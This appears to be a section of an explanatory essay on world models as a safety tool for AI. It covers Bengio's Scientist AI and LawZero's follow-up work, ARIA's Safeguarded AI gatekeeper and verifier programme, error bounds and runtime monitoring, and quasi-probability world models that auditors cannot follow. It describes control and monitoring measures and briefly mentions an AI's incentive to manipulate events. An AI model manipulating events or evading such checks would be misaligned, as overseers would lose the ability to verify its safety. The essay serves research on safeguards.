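Instead of writing one model, an AI could infer a whole distribution of them from data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part, the world model, generates causal theories. Each theory T receives a weight that depends on how well it explains the data D and how briefly it can be written:

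P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−length of T in bits)

Each extra bit halves a theory's weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. To answer a question, the system takes a weighted average of all the theories' predictions.

Suppose we know only that the tank settled at 20 litres with the tap at 2, and an AI proposes to plug half of the hole. If the leak is linear, the tank would settle at 40 litres, but under Torricelli's law it would rise towards 80 and overflow. The two theories fit the data equally well. If Torricelli's law takes one more bit to write, it has half the weight of the linear theory, and the probability of an overflow is one third. A safety check that blocks any action with more than a 1 per cent chance of harm would stop the AI. A system that used only the theory with the greater weight would predict 40 litres and no overflow.

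The result depends heavily on the language the system writes its theories in. If Torricelli's law took ten more bits than the linear theory, the probability of an overflow would be about 0.1 per cent and the check would allow the plug. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language is an important question. More data, such as the outflow at a second volume, would also help.

Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be readable because short causal explanations resemble those of human science. Such theories may tend to be readable, but this isn't guaranteed. As Rowan and Doostan argued about equations, a short formula can still be meaningless to its reader. Bengio and colleagues also allow a theory to include a fitted machine-learning predictor, but only when the system finds nothing more compact.

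The answers are a bigger problem because they come from a neural network. Averaging over every possible theory would take far too much computing, so this network, which Bengio and colleagues call the inference machine, learns to estimate the result. They accept that the more precise answer "will generally remain uninterpretable", though a user could ask for increasingly detailed explanations. The inference machine is therefore much like a surrogate. Bengio and colleagues argue that its training has a single correct solution, which it should approach as computing power increases. With limited computing, the system could still miss a good theory. They compare the search to looking for every mountain on Earth with only an altimeter. Giving the system all existing scientific theories would at least prevent it from overlooking those.

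### What researchers had built by late 2026

When Bengio and colleagues published their plan, researchers had tried the methods for inferring causal theories only on specialised problems, where the theories were short enough for a fairly small neural network to generate. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, has since developed the design. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that judges them. The training data separate facts from people's statements, so "someone wrote that the tank is safe" does not count as "the tank is safe". Training also gives the system no feedback about the later effects of its predictions, so it has no incentive to steer events. LawZero has published a formal safety case based on this property, but a predictor with no incentive to manipulate anyone could still be unreadable.

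Published tests of a complete Scientist AI are hard to find. LawZero's *Research* page lists the original plan, the overview by Fornasiere and colleagues, and an experiment on whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their own activations. None of them measures how well a working Scientist AI predicts or how readable its theories are. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia for training and evaluating the system's core components at scale.

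The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the other main effort, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million, according to ARIA's page on the programme. Dalrymple designed the programme, which runs from 2024 to the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that provides such guarantees.

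Both aims have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had improved so fast that a dedicated team to train specialised models no longer seemed worthwhile. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's current director, Ammann, moved the £18 million for that work to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. ARIA cancelled the planned second phase, on physical applications, and made cybersecurity the priority.

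A team called SAILS interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA does not report how accurately these models predict the behaviour of a real supply chain.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because formal verification already works there. In an earlier American programme, HACMS, verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But cybersecurity needs much simpler world models. For a program that translates code from one language to another, Dalrymple and colleagues need only assumptions about the program's inputs and what an attacker can do. Success there would show that AI can help people produce proofs, but not that anyone can write a readable and accurate model of a hospital. Ammann notes that as AI does more of the proving,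 people will need to focus on auditing the specifications and assumptions.

### Modelling people

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that because most harm from AI involves people, a world model used for safety must cover the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one. Worden also wants it written in symbols or ordinary software, because a neural network would be too complicated for anyone to prove useful things about.

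Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself amount to a human-level AI. Their model therefore gives a set of things people might do, rather than predicting what they will do, and the verifier must show that the AI is safe for every one of them. For example, if a person can turn the tank's tap to any setting from 0 to 3 litres a minute, for whatever reason, and k stays at 0.1, a tank that starts below 30 litres will never exceed 30.

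This works well when the set is small. For a chatbot, a cautious set would include readers who misunderstand its advice or use it to hurt someone, so the verifier could approve almost nothing. To make the system useful, the modeller has to exclude some behaviour as too unlikely, which still requires predicting what people will do. The excluded behaviour would at least be written down, so others could dispute the exclusion.

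### When the audited model is wrong

An expert can approve every line of a model that is false. In the tank controller's proof, the engineers might have found the minimum leak rate of 0.05 by plugging half the hole and catching 1 litre a minute in a bucket while the tank held 20 litres. The measurement and the algebra are both right, but if the water follows Torricelli's law, it will rise past 40 litres towards 80 and overflow the tank at 60.

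Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the chance of such errors in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that it proves safe for n steps is really safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With one step a minute, this gives 24 per cent for a full day if ε is one in a thousand, and 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million. The guarantee therefore depends on an accurate estimate of ε, which the proof does not supply.

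They also recommend monitoring the system while it runs. A volume above 40 litres is impossible under the engineers' model, so a gauge that shows 41 proves the model wrong. The volume in the half-plugged tank would then be rising by less than 0.6 litres a minute, which leaves more than half an hour to shut the tap before the tank overflows. Not every system gives such a warning, and some cannot simply stop. A self-driving car, for example, needs a backup controller that can bring it to a safe halt.

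Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the broader objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must itself be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This is a reasonable argument for accuracy, but it does not show that people could read those models. The second, stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least makes those assumptions visible.

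### Small models that nobody can read

Developers could also use a world model as a test environment, in which the AI acts and the model returns the consequences. Detailed simulations take a lot of computation, so *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies how far a developer can shrink a world model without changing anything the AI could observe.

Their models have internal states. Each action produces an outcome and moves the model to another state, with certain probabilities. One way to shrink a model is to merge states that behave identically. For instance, if the AI can't see the colour of the tank and the colour affects nothing else, the model doesn't need separate states for a red tank and a blue one.

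Rosas and colleagues show that a developer can sometimes get a smaller model than merging gives by allowing "quasi-probabilities", which add up to 1 but may be negative. Suppose a model gives state A a weight of 1.2 and state B a weight of −0.2, and an alarm sounds with probability 0.5 in A and 0.1 in B. The model's prediction for the alarm is 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, which is a valid probability. But nobody can say what it means to be in state B with a probability of −0.2, or simulate one possible history by choosing states at random. An auditor could check the model's predictions but not follow how it reached them.

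This limits only the smallest models, and a developer who can use more memory can keep ordinary probabilities. Rosas and colleagues describe a model that keeps them. It treats two histories as the same state if they lead to the same predictions for every future course of action. Its states have a definite meaning because anyone with a record of the past can work out which one applies. The model generally needs more memory than the compressed version, which could be a serious problem for a developer who has to run millions of tests.
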